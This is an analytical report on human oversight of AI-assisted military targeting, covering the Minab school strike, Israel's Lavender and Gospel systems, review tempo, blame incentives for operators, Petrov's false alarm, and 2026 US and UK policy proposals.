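One target on the first day was a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Klare puts the number at over 170, most of them pupils. The building had once belonged to a military complex.

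The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that an initial American inquiry pointed to a US military strike, probably because of an intelligence error on the target list. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reports that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Others missed the note, and the systems holding the information were not connected.

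Somebody did look at the site again, saw that it had changed and wrote it down, which is the most valuable kind of human check. But the observation did not reach the people who made the decision, although there were years in which to pass it on. The screeners' doubts in Uruzgan also failed to reach the decision-makers, but in that case there were only three hours.

Reports differ on whether AI was to blame for the school strike in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites unnamed sources who say early speculation about AI was wrong, while EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Both could be true. If a database lists a school as part of a military complex, software that draws on it may well recommend the school as a target, and a person who checks the recommendation against the same database will find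 that it matches. Officials could fairly call this human error, because people failed to update the record, but the software would also have passed on the error and the human review would have failed to stop it.

Maven's accuracy at identifying objects would have made little difference here, because software could correctly identify the school as a large building without showing who was inside. A recent image might have helped if somebody had compared it with the record and questioned why a site listed as military had a schoolyard.

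Software could also have done that comparison. Each site on the American lists has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and agencies and commands are responsible for keeping the intelligence behind it current. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, drawing on the Washington Post, reports that the military added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and that the volume of material may have overwhelmed Central Command's analysts. A program that flagged every record older than a year, or every note that contradicted a target's listed use, would have suited this problem well. It would have checked people's work, much as Auto-GCAS monitors a pilot's flying.

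The US military has been slow to review what went wrong in the Iran school strike. Analysts assess the damage from a strike in stages, and the first two establish whether the weapon hit and damaged its target. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, published by CNN, says these two stages were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. Leaders then held off for months on ordering the standard intelligence review that would have helped determine what had happened. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says a separate investigation had begun in March and had interviewed service members involved in the strike.

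In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings. Lawmakers demanded the findings later that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The inquiry was still unpublished in late October, when David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, given American policy, but it would be more useful to know what that person saw, how long they had, and whether anything on the screen showed how old the record was.

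Similar mistakes have happened without Maven being blamed. Lawfare recalls an American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified them. It argues that the presence of AI is not the real problem and holds the Defense Department responsible. This is a fair warning against assuming that older methods were safe. But as Semafor also points out, AI can change the number of mistakes even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose one target record in 1,000 is as badly out of date as the one for Minab. A campaign against 100 targets would probably not come across such a record, while a campaign against 13,000 would be expected to come across about 13, even if every reviewer worked as carefully as before.

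### Lavender, Gospel and twenty seconds

The best-known claim about hurried review comes from Israel's war in Gaza, where Israeli forces have used two decision-support systems. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender marks people suspected of belonging to armed groups. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mostly to make sure the target was a man. According to the accounts, Lavender's error rate was about 10 percent.

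The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

The officers described what they did, while much of the military's reply described what its rules require. An army can require independent examination and still have officers who spend only 20 seconds on it, which makes the oversight nominal. The accounts could also be accurate about these six people but misleading about everyone else. An outsider cannot tell whether they are typical without records of how long reviewers took and how many targets they refused.

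If the officer described his check correctly, it could catch one kind of mistake. The armed groups' fighters are men, so a woman's voice on the phone would reveal that Lavender had the wrong person. The check could not reveal that the system had wrongly marked a man as a fighter. Twenty seconds may be enough time to catch a mistake that the reviewer knows how to look for, but the same reviewer could spend ten minutes on a file and still miss a mistake that left no trace in it.

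In December 2024 the Washington Post published an investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin that described a dispute inside Israel's military intelligence about the quality of what its AI systems produced and whether people had examined the systems' recommendations closely enough. The dispute suggests that careful review was not universal, or at least not evident to everyone in the service.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the same investigation differently. In a footnote, they say the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the results reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. On this view, the operators were carrying out a policy rather than trusting a computer too much.

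A system like Lavender needs a cut-off score above which it counts someone as a suspect, and a person has to choose that score. With a lower cut-off, the system identifies more real fighters but also marks more people who are not fighters. An operator who approves a name above the cut-off may therefore be doing precisely what her commander wants. Shereshevsky and his colleagues' experiments with Israeli personnel also count slightly against the idea that operators were simply deferring to software.

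However, the footnote appears in a paper about American cadets and relies on one newspaper investigation. It also presents the commanders' cut-off and the operators' haste as competing explanations, although a low cut-off can cause haste. The table uses invented numbers for a staff of fixed size.

| | High cut-off | Low cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| People marked | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrongly marked | 50 | 750 |
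| Review time for each person | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Share of errors the reviewers catch | 60% | 30% |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 525 |

If the reviewers had still caught 60 percent of the errors at the low cut-off, 300 would have got through. The lower cut-off alone therefore lets through 280 more errors, and the hurried review lets through another 225. The commander made the queue five times as long, and retraining the reviewers would do little while it stayed that length.

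Kahn and colleagues also equate the accepted levels of confidence with Israel's rules of engagement, which can conflate how sure an officer must be that a person is a fighter with how many bystanders the officer may expect to kill in attacking him. A reviewer who identifies every fighter correctly can still approve strikes that kill many civilians, if the rules allow it. Better checking of the software would reduce deaths from mistaken identity but not deaths that commanders had accepted in advance. The number of civilians killed is therefore poor evidence, by itself, of how well anyone checked the machine.

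### How much time does each target get?

The worry about tempo is mostly about how much time reviewers have for each target. No public source gives the number of people who reviewed targets in the Iran war, so the calculations below assume a cell of 20, like the 18th Airborne Corps's, with each person spending 12 hours a day only on reviewing targets.

| Pace | Time one person could spend on each target |
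|---|---|
| The corps's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour | 1.2 minutes |
| 1,000 targets in a day, all reviewed that day | 14 minutes |
| 400 targets a day | 36 minutes |
| 1,000 targets reviewed over the previous 30 days | 7.2 hours |

Central Command surely had more than 20 people, which would make the review times for the war longer. But they had other work, and they had to review the targets they refused as well as those they approved. Several people may also have had to review each target.

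The calculations suggest that the pace of the Iran campaign does not prove that anyone approved targets in seconds. This is especially true of the first day, because staff can review fixed targets such as buildings weeks before a war starts. The later pace of 300 to 500 a day may be better evidence, since staff would be running out of prepared targets and would have to review new ones as they arrived. Even then, a competent staff could have spent half an hour on each, though whether it did is unknown. At the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, however, the whole cell could give each decision little more than a minute of one person's time, and a single commander approving every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each.

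An average can also hide the busiest periods. Reviewers can easily check forty nominations spread over a day, but not forty that arrive in ten minutes, particularly if some are missile launchers about to move. They would have to let some launchers go or approve some targets without checking them. If their commander has told them that speed wins the war, they would probably approve the targets, though no published data from Maven can confirm this guess.

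A commander who wants more targets a day can add reviewers, shorten the reviews or accept weaker evidence. Only adding reviewers doesn't have to let more errors through, but it gives up some of the staff savings that made Maven attractive. Software can help by doing the clerical part of a review, such as fetching the latest picture of a site, which would leave more of the half hour for judgement. Reviewers could lose that extra time if the commander then asks for twice as many targets.

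Minab is evidence of a slower effect. The record had been wrong for years, so a reviewer who spent ten more minutes on it that day, using the same database, would probably still have approved the strike. An analyst with time to recheck old entries before the war might have saved the school, but in those weeks the military was adding hundreds of new ones.

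## Who is blamed when an operator follows or overrules the machine?

A reviewer with plenty of time and good information may still approve a target she doubts if she expects a refusal to cause her more trouble. Her superiors will judge her once they know the outcome, and they may treat a mistaken refusal much more harshly than a mistaken approval, or the reverse.

### What each mistake costs the operator

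The table gives hypothetical penalties for operators in two military units. The safe career choice is to defer to the machine in unit A and to overrule it in unit B.

| The operator | The machine was | What other people see | Penalty in unit A | Penalty in unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it | Right | A routine success | 0 | 0 |
| Follows it | Wrong | A wrong attack that the system recommended | 2 | 18 |
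| Overrules it | Right | A missed target, and one person who refused it | 18 | 2 |
| Overrules it | Wrong | Usually nothing | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the operator thinks there is a probability p that the machine is wrong. Let F be the penalty for following wrong advice and R the penalty for overruling right advice. Her expected penalty is p × F if she follows the machine and (1 − p) × R if she overrules it, so overruling is safer for her only when p is greater than R ÷ (F + R). In unit A that threshold is 90 percent, so approving a target can protect her career even when she thinks the target is probably wrong. In unit B it is 10 percent, so she would reject a target even if she was 85 percent sure of it.

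A commander can lead operators to defer to the machine, or to refuse its recommendations, without ordering either. Requiring a written reason for every refusal, but not for approvals, encourages operators to defer. They are more likely to refuse if the commander dismisses an officer over one wrong strike but ignores missed targets.

The right threshold for refusing depends on how much harm each mistake does. If a wrong attack is four times as bad as a missed target, operators should refuse whenever the chance that the attack is wrong is above 20 percent. A command could encourage this by penalising wrong approvals four times as heavily as wrong refusals. Raising both penalties in the same proportion would leave the threshold unchanged but give everyone more reason to hide mistakes.

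Penalties also matter only if somebody discovers the mistake. An air defence crew that shoots down a friendly jet usually finds out within minutes, but an analyst who wrongly identifies a man as a fighter may never find out. Suppose a command sets a penalty of 10 for both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, but discovers only one in five wrong approvals and every wrong refusal. The expected penalty for a wrong approval falls to 2, so an operator trying to minimise penalties would refuse only if the chance that the machine was wrong exceeded 83 percent, instead of 50. Equal penalties can therefore encourage deference to the machine if nobody investigates strikes.

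Few operators make this calculation at the console. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought they were under attack, so they were probably not thinking about their careers. Incentives are more likely to influence operators gradually, as they see what happens to colleagues. The table also leaves out a third option, passing the decision to a superior.

### Stanislav Petrov's night shift

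On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's early-warning system for nuclear attack. The safe choice for him was to pass the decision up the chain of command. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

Petrov described the night in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren sounded, and a red screen displayed the word "launch". The system reported an American missile and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It then reported four more missiles, and the message changed to "missile strike". Petrov's job was to inform the leadership, and protocol required him to base his decision on the computer readouts.

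Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alerts. Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, though the protocol treated the operators only as a support service. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*, he also expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was not fully reliable. The strength of the alert also made him suspicious, because it had supposedly passed 28 or 29 levels of checks and he was not sure this was possible in the circumstances.

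Petrov called army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. He knew he was right only when 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened. An investigation found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a launch, according to a Washington Post report quoted by the National Security Archive.

*Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses Petrov to illustrate the value of intuition, saying that the information did not feel right to him. This undersells him, because he had a second source of information, an idea of what a real attack would look like, and some knowledge of the machine's weaknesses. Armed forces can give other officers all three, but they cannot give them intuition. However, Petrov was recalling the night decades later and may have remembered his reasoning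 as tidier than it was.

Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then interrogated him repeatedly, and finally reprimanded him for errors in his logbook. If he had reported an attack, he told the BBC, "nobody would have said a word against it". His case belongs in the bottom row of the table, where the penalty is zero, but in practice a correct refusal can embarrass whoever is responsible for the machine. Petrov kept quiet for ten years because he thought the system's failure was shameful for the Soviet army.

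Petrov's case is very weak evidence that a human check works, though people often cite it as proof. Even a check that works only 5 percent of the time can succeed once. The case is also not a random test, because people remember it for ending well. And it shows only how he responded to a false alarm. An officer who disbelieved every alert would have done the same that night and then ignored a real attack.

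Petrov thought his colleagues would have raised the alarm. He said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education and that the others were professional soldiers "taught to give and obey orders". If he was right, the Soviet Union's safeguard depended on which officer was on duty. But a colleague's report might not have started a war, because the leaders who received it could have asked why there were only five missiles and why the radar showed none.

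### Feeling less responsible

Petrov said he knew that nobody could correct any mistake he made. People may feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Participants played drone operators and decided whether to attack a group of enemies. Some scenarios clearly justified an attack and some clearly ruled it out. Others were moral dilemmas, in which an attack could harm civilians but holding back could endanger allied troops.

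Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds for each decision, and an AI advised them on some of the decisions. They then saw a picture of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100. Ratings averaged 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. The average was 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4 seconds, and this drop under time pressure was larger in the dilemmas.

The effect of the AI is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, at six points or 3 percent of the scale. Participants who had advice still felt strongly responsible. Their ratings may also partly reflect how they felt about the outcome they had just seen.

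Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make people rely too much on the AI. The lower responsibility ratings do not support this, although the researchers suggest they do. Someone can feel slightly less responsible and check just as carefully. Participants attacked in 96 percent of the clear cases for attack, 60 percent of the dilemmas and 2 percent of the clear cases against, and the researchers report no effect of AI advice or time pressure on these rates. However, the published statistics imply that this analysis covered only about 28 of the 36 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers also do not report how often the AI was wrong or how often people followed it when it was.

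A study by Tatasciore and Loft, which Salatino and colleagues cite, is better evidence about time pressure. Participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions using automated advice, and they detected fewer errors in the advice when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

### Who absorbs the blame

An operator who feels less responsible is not necessarily blamed less. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people judged humans and robots facing the same dilemma. People tended to blame humans more for harmful actions and robots more for harmful failures to act. If the public judges military decisions this way, it will blame an operator more for approving a bad strike than for refusing a good one. A commander who is counting targets may have the opposite priorities, so refusing a good strike can still hurt the operator's career.

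Such intuitions can also influence legal judgments. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out that legal decisions about what caused a harm often rest on common sense. But the studies that Tossell and colleagues review do not show how a military board, which has its own rules about command, would assign blame.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines blame after real accidents. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

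One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots kept pulling the nose up when he needed to lower it. French investigators listed failures of training, communication and feedback from the aircraft's systems, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on that model, but had not yet replaced them on this aircraft.

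Elish argues that the certification rules made it likely that the pilot would be blamed. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does and the plane still crashes, the failure can only be the pilot's. Officials can reason the same way about a decision-support system. Because the software only recommends, they can truthfully say that a person decided, even if the screen was misleading.

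Tesla proposed a similar arrangement in 2015, in which the driver would approve each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. The click transfers responsibility to the driver without giving her any new information about the traffic.

When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault, but that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's original automatic braking, which was off while Uber's software was driving, would probably have stopped it in time.

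The driver may have been watching a video, however, and this points to a difficulty with Elish's idea, because the operators in her cases usually did make mistakes. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because of misleading instrument readings about the water level. Showing that the wrong person was blamed requires a way to compare how much control each person had, and Elish does not provide one. She also chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often operators are wrongly blamed.

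Elish offers a counterexample. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame fell on the manufacturer's software. Elish points to two differences. The technicians had no way of knowing the machine had malfunctioned unless patients reported pain. The public also did not learn of the accidents until nearly two years after the first, and by then investigators had established that the manufacturer was at fault.

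This suggests that operators are most exposed to blame when news breaks quickly and they appear to have had a chance to intervene. With a human in the loop, someone will always appear to have had that chance.

Military cases fit the idea only partly, because blame often falls on people senior to the nearest operator. After the 2003 F-18 shootdown, a board recommended reprimanding the tactical director at battalion headquarters, not the soldiers at the launcher. Investigators of the Gettysburg shootdown and the Uruzgan strike also faulted commanders or their headquarters. These commanders and staffs had real power to prevent the attacks, so blaming them was not simply a way to protect the equipment.

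Blame rarely reaches the people who designed or bought the machine. Published accounts of the American shootdowns, including the Vincennes case, do not identify any designer or procurement official whom the military punished. It makes more sense to blame a captain than a radar operator, but punishing either one does not improve the displays on other ships.

Balis and O'Neill describe how the French Army made a supervisor answer for a machine's work. When the army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in them. The army then required the machine's supervisor to jump with a randomly chosen parachute the machine had packed. This helped restore the soldiers' trust and gave the supervisor a strong reason to find faults. No such arrangement is available for targeting software, because its mistakes mostly kill people in other countries rather than the people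 who supervise it.

### When the commander likes the machine

Objecting to a recommendation is harder when a superior has endorsed the system behind it. Defense One reports that Pentagon leaders are pushing for wider use of AI tools, and Lushenko's surveys suggest that officers feel obliged to support such tools even when they do not trust them. In what Balis and O’Neill call "decision-based evidence making", commanders sometimes demand new intelligence when the first report contradicts what they already believe. Software that answers in seconds would make this practice easier, because a commander could keep changing the question until he got the answer he wanted.

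Balis and O'Neill also say that people are more inclined to accept expert opinion than to doubt it, whether it comes from a person or a machine. Tossell and colleagues found some support for this among 62 American cadets who had worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing all the civilians. After hearing this, 48.8 percent of the cadets with the robot and 47.6 percent of those with the human changed their answer.

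The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. No comparison group answered the questions without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because the researchers asked again. Still, these cadets were easily swayed on a matter of life and death, even though the adviser had no power to punish them.

Orders may also affect how far people feel that their actions are their own. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Belgian participants could give another person a painful electric shock in exchange for money. Sometimes they chose freely, and sometimes an experimenter told them what to do. Each key press triggered a tone, and participants estimated the delay between the two. People usually perceive this delay as shorter when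 they act voluntarily, so researchers use short estimates as an indirect sign of a stronger sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens.

Civilian students gave shorter estimates when they chose freely than when they followed orders. Junior officer cadets gave similar estimates in both cases, because their sense of agency was weaker than the students' even when they chose freely. It made no difference whether a ranked officer or a civilian gave the orders. In a second study, privates resembled the junior cadets, while senior cadets showed the same pattern as the civilians.

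Caspar and colleagues suggest that officer training, which emphasizes personal accountability, may explain the senior cadets' result. This is plausible but far from established, because they compared different people at one point in time. When choosing freely, the senior cadets differed significantly from the privates but not from the junior cadets.

The researchers also checked whether cadets with a weak sense of agency tended to drop out, which could have produced the same result even if training had no effect. Instead, the junior cadets who stayed had a weaker sense of agency than those who left. This supports the training explanation, but it also raises the possibility that armies lose some of the people who feel most strongly that their choices are their own.

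None of this shows that privates would be worse at overruling a machine, because estimates of a delay do not measure willingness to object. Those estimates can also contradict what people say about themselves. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes an experiment in which people working with a virtual partner said they felt less responsible, while their time estimates suggested a stronger sense of agency.

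Military hierarchy can also encourage dissent. Under mission command, which most Western armies use to some extent, a commander sets out the intended result and leaves subordinates free to decide how to achieve it. An operator who rejects a strike because it would defeat the commander's purpose is therefore obeying the commander. But if the commander's stated purpose is to attack faster, the same principle gives the operator a reason to approve the strike.

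Balis and O'Neill warn that AI could weaken mission command by giving senior commanders an unprecedented view of what small units are doing and tempting them to take control. A subordinate has less freedom to refuse if a general can watch her do it. This is an informed prediction rather than an observation, because it draws on existing literature and on interviews from 2021 and 2022, when British forces were only beginning to use AI in command.

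Caspar and colleagues point out that soldiers also have a legal duty to disobey illegal orders. This protects an operator whose commander tells her to approve strikes on people she knows are civilians. It helps much less with an ordinary machine error, because a wrong target nomination usually looks lawful. A reviewer who suspected that the record for the school in Minab was out of date would have had a doubt about the facts, not an illegal order to disobey. To act on a doubt like that, she would need a commander willing to defend her even if the record turned out to be correct.

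## What has been tried to make human oversight real, and does it work?

A supportive commander does little to help an operator who cannot tell when the machine is wrong. Armed forces have tried to help operators catch these errors through training, qualifications, reporting channels and written rules. The US Army has been trying the longest, because it had to decide what to do with Patriot after Patriot crews killed three friendly airmen in 2003.

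### Teaching Patriot crews to doubt the system

Hawley, who led the Army's internal work on crew vigilance after the shootdowns, thinks the Army's most important reform was accepting that Patriot can be wrong. Instructors began to use incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach crews how to query the system for evidence for or against its classification of an object. The Army also added another layer of oversight to the decision to fire, and as of 2017 the Air Force still had to authorise any Patriot shot.

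These changes address the right mistake, but crews may have learned to recognise a repeat of the 2003 accidents and not accidents that unfold differently. Hawley reports that similar incidents still happened during later tests of Patriot software upgrades, especially when a test departed from the plan and crews met a situation they had not trained for. He gives no numbers, so the incidents may have become rarer. Still, the discouraging results of these tests are the closest thing to public evidence on how well the reforms work.

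Hawley's explanation is that the Army changed what it taught but did not make individual courses or unit training substantially longer. It added most of the new material to an old curriculum and did not adopt the new approaches that specialists had recommended. Soldiers also moved to other jobs before they became really proficient, which no course can fix. Hawley was not a neutral judge, because the Army had ignored his advice before. He wrote this in 2017, and the Army may have done more since.

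Hawley objects to relying on more simulator time because a person is most needed in extreme situations, which are the hardest to simulate, and routine sessions do not build the skills for them. He recommends hands-on training with "tough cases" that stretch a crew's understanding of the system. He says researchers in his field are very good at predicting what kinds of errors will occur, though not when or how often, so instructors should be able to write good cases.

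### Certificates and screens

Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations set qualification standards for users, and perhaps make them requalify when the technology changes. They also recommend that designers keep interfaces consistent and explain any changes to people who know the old version, and that organisations review their policies regularly so that the rules still fit what the system can do. The evidence for all three recommendations comes from case studies of accidents, which can show that something was missing but not how many accidents it would have prevented.

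In December 2023, after American regulators had examined nearly a thousand crashes, Tesla recalled two million cars to update their driver-assistance software. The update made warnings more prominent and could suspend the steering feature if a driver repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla required no training or test, and drivers could skip the written summary. Four months later, regulators opened a new investigation that also covered the update. Kahn and colleagues say it was not yet clear whether the changes worked.

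An army can require operators to pass an exam before they use the console, which Tesla did not do. The US Army certified its Patriot crews before 2003, but they qualified by carrying out drills correctly. A certificate is evidence of real oversight only if the exam includes wrong recommendations from the system and candidates can fail for approving them.

The advice about consistent design fits the F-18 shootdown, since the standby arrangement had turned a routine order to get ready into an order to fire. An on-screen warning that the next launcher made ready would fire might have saved the pilot, and would have cost much less than a longer training course.

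Experiments more directly support two other remedies. Tatasciore and Loft's results favour giving reviewers more time, and those of *Beyond AI advice* favour having reviewers judge separately from the machine. Armed forces could easily test separate judgment by hiding the software's label until the analyst has entered her own. But she would then have to examine every image herself, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

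### Somebody to report to

Kahn and her co-authors worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Another CSET report, *AI for Military Decision-Making*, recommends putting responsible AI officers in military units. Each would act much like a unit's safety officer, passing on new guidance, teaching colleagues about AI and reporting incidents.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that 17 organisations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, have each appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. These officers submit annual statements, backed by evidence that auditors can check, but do not test systems themselves. Some organisations also have working-level officers who can take problems to the senior one, and the ministry cites a CSET recommendation in support of this role.

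The ministry calls these working-level officers "a model for success", but it does not report how many incidents they have raised or whether anyone changed a system as a result. Its evidence is statements by the officials who run the scheme. The ministry is more open about the difficulties. It describes the whole effort as being at a "formative stage", and the officials all named a shortage of qualified people as the biggest challenge. More than half of the organisations had introduced training and guidance on AI ethics, but this is different from practice at catching wrong recommendations.

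There is still a good case for reporting channels, because known failures have involved people who noticed a problem but could not get word to anyone who needed it. Sailors on the Gettysburg knew of faults in the friend-or-foe system that the watch was unaware of, and an analyst had noticed that the site in Minab had changed. A local officer whose job was to follow up such reports might have helped in either case.

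The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, would do something similar on a larger scale by creating a central repository of incidents modelled on aviation safety reporting. Operators could report doubts about a system's reliability or its display "without fear of reprisal". The repository would also record cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked that target. This provision is especially valuable because it would capture errors that somebody stopped, which accident inquiries leave out.

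Even a good repository would not show what share of errors reviewers catch, because people can't report errors they don't notice. The number of reports is also hard to interpret. A unit that files 40 reports a year may have worse software than a unit that files two, or its commander may just encourage reporting.

### Counting the errors that reviewers catch

Planting known errors would avoid this problem. A targeting staff could mix false nominations in with the real ones, record what each reviewer did with them, and remove any approved ones before they reach a firing unit. Airport security already uses a version of this, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags and records whether the screener reports them.

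No armed force appears to have published results of this kind for a targeting staff or an air defence crew. Some may keep them secret because knowing how often reviewers miss decoys could help an enemy. But a force could disclose that it runs such tests without publishing the scores.

Estimating how often reviewers catch errors takes a manageable number of planted ones. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to between 53 and 67 percent. A staff that handles 400 nominations a day, with one in every hundred planted, would reach 200 planted errors in 50 days. The staff would also need to check a sample of the refusals to find out how many good nominations the reviewers reject.

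Planted errors could improve oversight as well as measure it. Reviewers who almost never see a mistake tend to stop looking for one, and a regular supply of false nominations gives them a reason to keep looking. The method fails if reviewers can easily recognise the planted errors, or if a commander who expects a poor score warns the staff when a test is coming.

Logging overrides is easier but less informative, because a reviewer who refuses 80 of 1,000 nominations may be refusing the wrong ones. Logs are still worth having, since a record of how long each file stayed open would have done much to settle the argument over whether Israeli officers spent only 20 seconds on each target. Kelly's bill would require records of the operator's actions along with the system's data and logic. Without the operator's record, investigators could examine why the software proposed a mistaken target but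 not how the review missed the mistake.

### What the rules ask of an operator

Most official policies mention human judgment, but they differ in whether the human has to be any good at judging.

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require anyone to approve each target. ARI, an American advocacy group for AI regulation, notes in an April 2026 paper that the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive regulates such weapons but does not ban them. It also calls for adequate training and for displays that trained operators can readily understand, so on paper it requires some competence too. But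 the directive is about weapons, and it does not clearly cover software such as Maven, which nominates targets but does not fire on them.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase "appropriate levels" has never been clearly defined. Vagueness has some advantages, because the right level for a missile defence battery would be reckless for a drone over a city. But it can also make a standard too easy to meet, as with "positive human control", which officials thought could be satisfied by merely having a person at the console.

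The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of other states have endorsed, says that people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its capabilities and limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration also covers decision-support systems, but it is not legally binding. The 2025 draft text of the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons also calls for measures against automation bias among operators, and for human judgement and control suited to the context.

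British policy calls for "context appropriate human involvement", and one of the UK Ministry of Defence's five ethical principles is that the relevant people must understand AI systems and their outputs. Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) turns the principles into detailed directives, but the ministry acknowledges that practical guidance for particular uses is still unfinished.

| Text | Status | What it asks of the human | Does the human have to be competent and informed? |
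|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy since 2023 | "Appropriate" judgment over the use of force | Partly, through training and readable displays |
| Political Declaration | Not legally binding | Judgments that take account of the context | Yes, including training against automation bias |
| UN expert group's text | Draft in 2025 | Judgement and control that suit the context | Partly, through measures against automation bias |
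| British policy | In force | Involvement that suits the context | Yes, in principle |
| Senate committee's defence bill | Not law by mid-October 2026 | Ability to supervise and stop the system | Partly, through adequate monitoring data |
| Kelly's bill | Introduced in June 2026 | "Informed human agency" | Yes, with regular tests of skill |

Kelly's bill is the only text in the table that would require testing whether operators can identify targets unaided. It would require regular assessments of that skill, certification in working with the machine, and retraining whenever the software changes. An operator could meet all these requirements and still approve most of the machine's errors, because the bill does not require anyone to measure the share she catches. The bill does call for the Pentagon's test office to publish benchmarks for "human-machine team performance", which could include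 that share if the office chose.

The bill also has a large loophole. Several of its design requirements, including the ability to supervise a weapon and stop it, apply only "when appropriate given system design". A contractor could argue that supervision is inappropriate for a weapon designed to work without it. Before the military could field such a weapon, the test office would have to decide whether it still allowed for "ultimate human responsibility".

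### New rules and orders to hurry

The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put parts of Kelly's bill into its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished in June 2026. The committee relied mainly on a proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Its text would turn the Pentagon's existing review process for autonomous weapons into law and require fail-safe mechanisms and records of how systems select targets. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that the text includes a central place to report incidents. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A House committee proposed its own programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication.

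None of this had become law by the autumn. A Senate vote to open debate failed on 14 July with 50 in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its version, but the Senate must pass one too before the chambers can negotiate, MeriTalk explains. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong protections.

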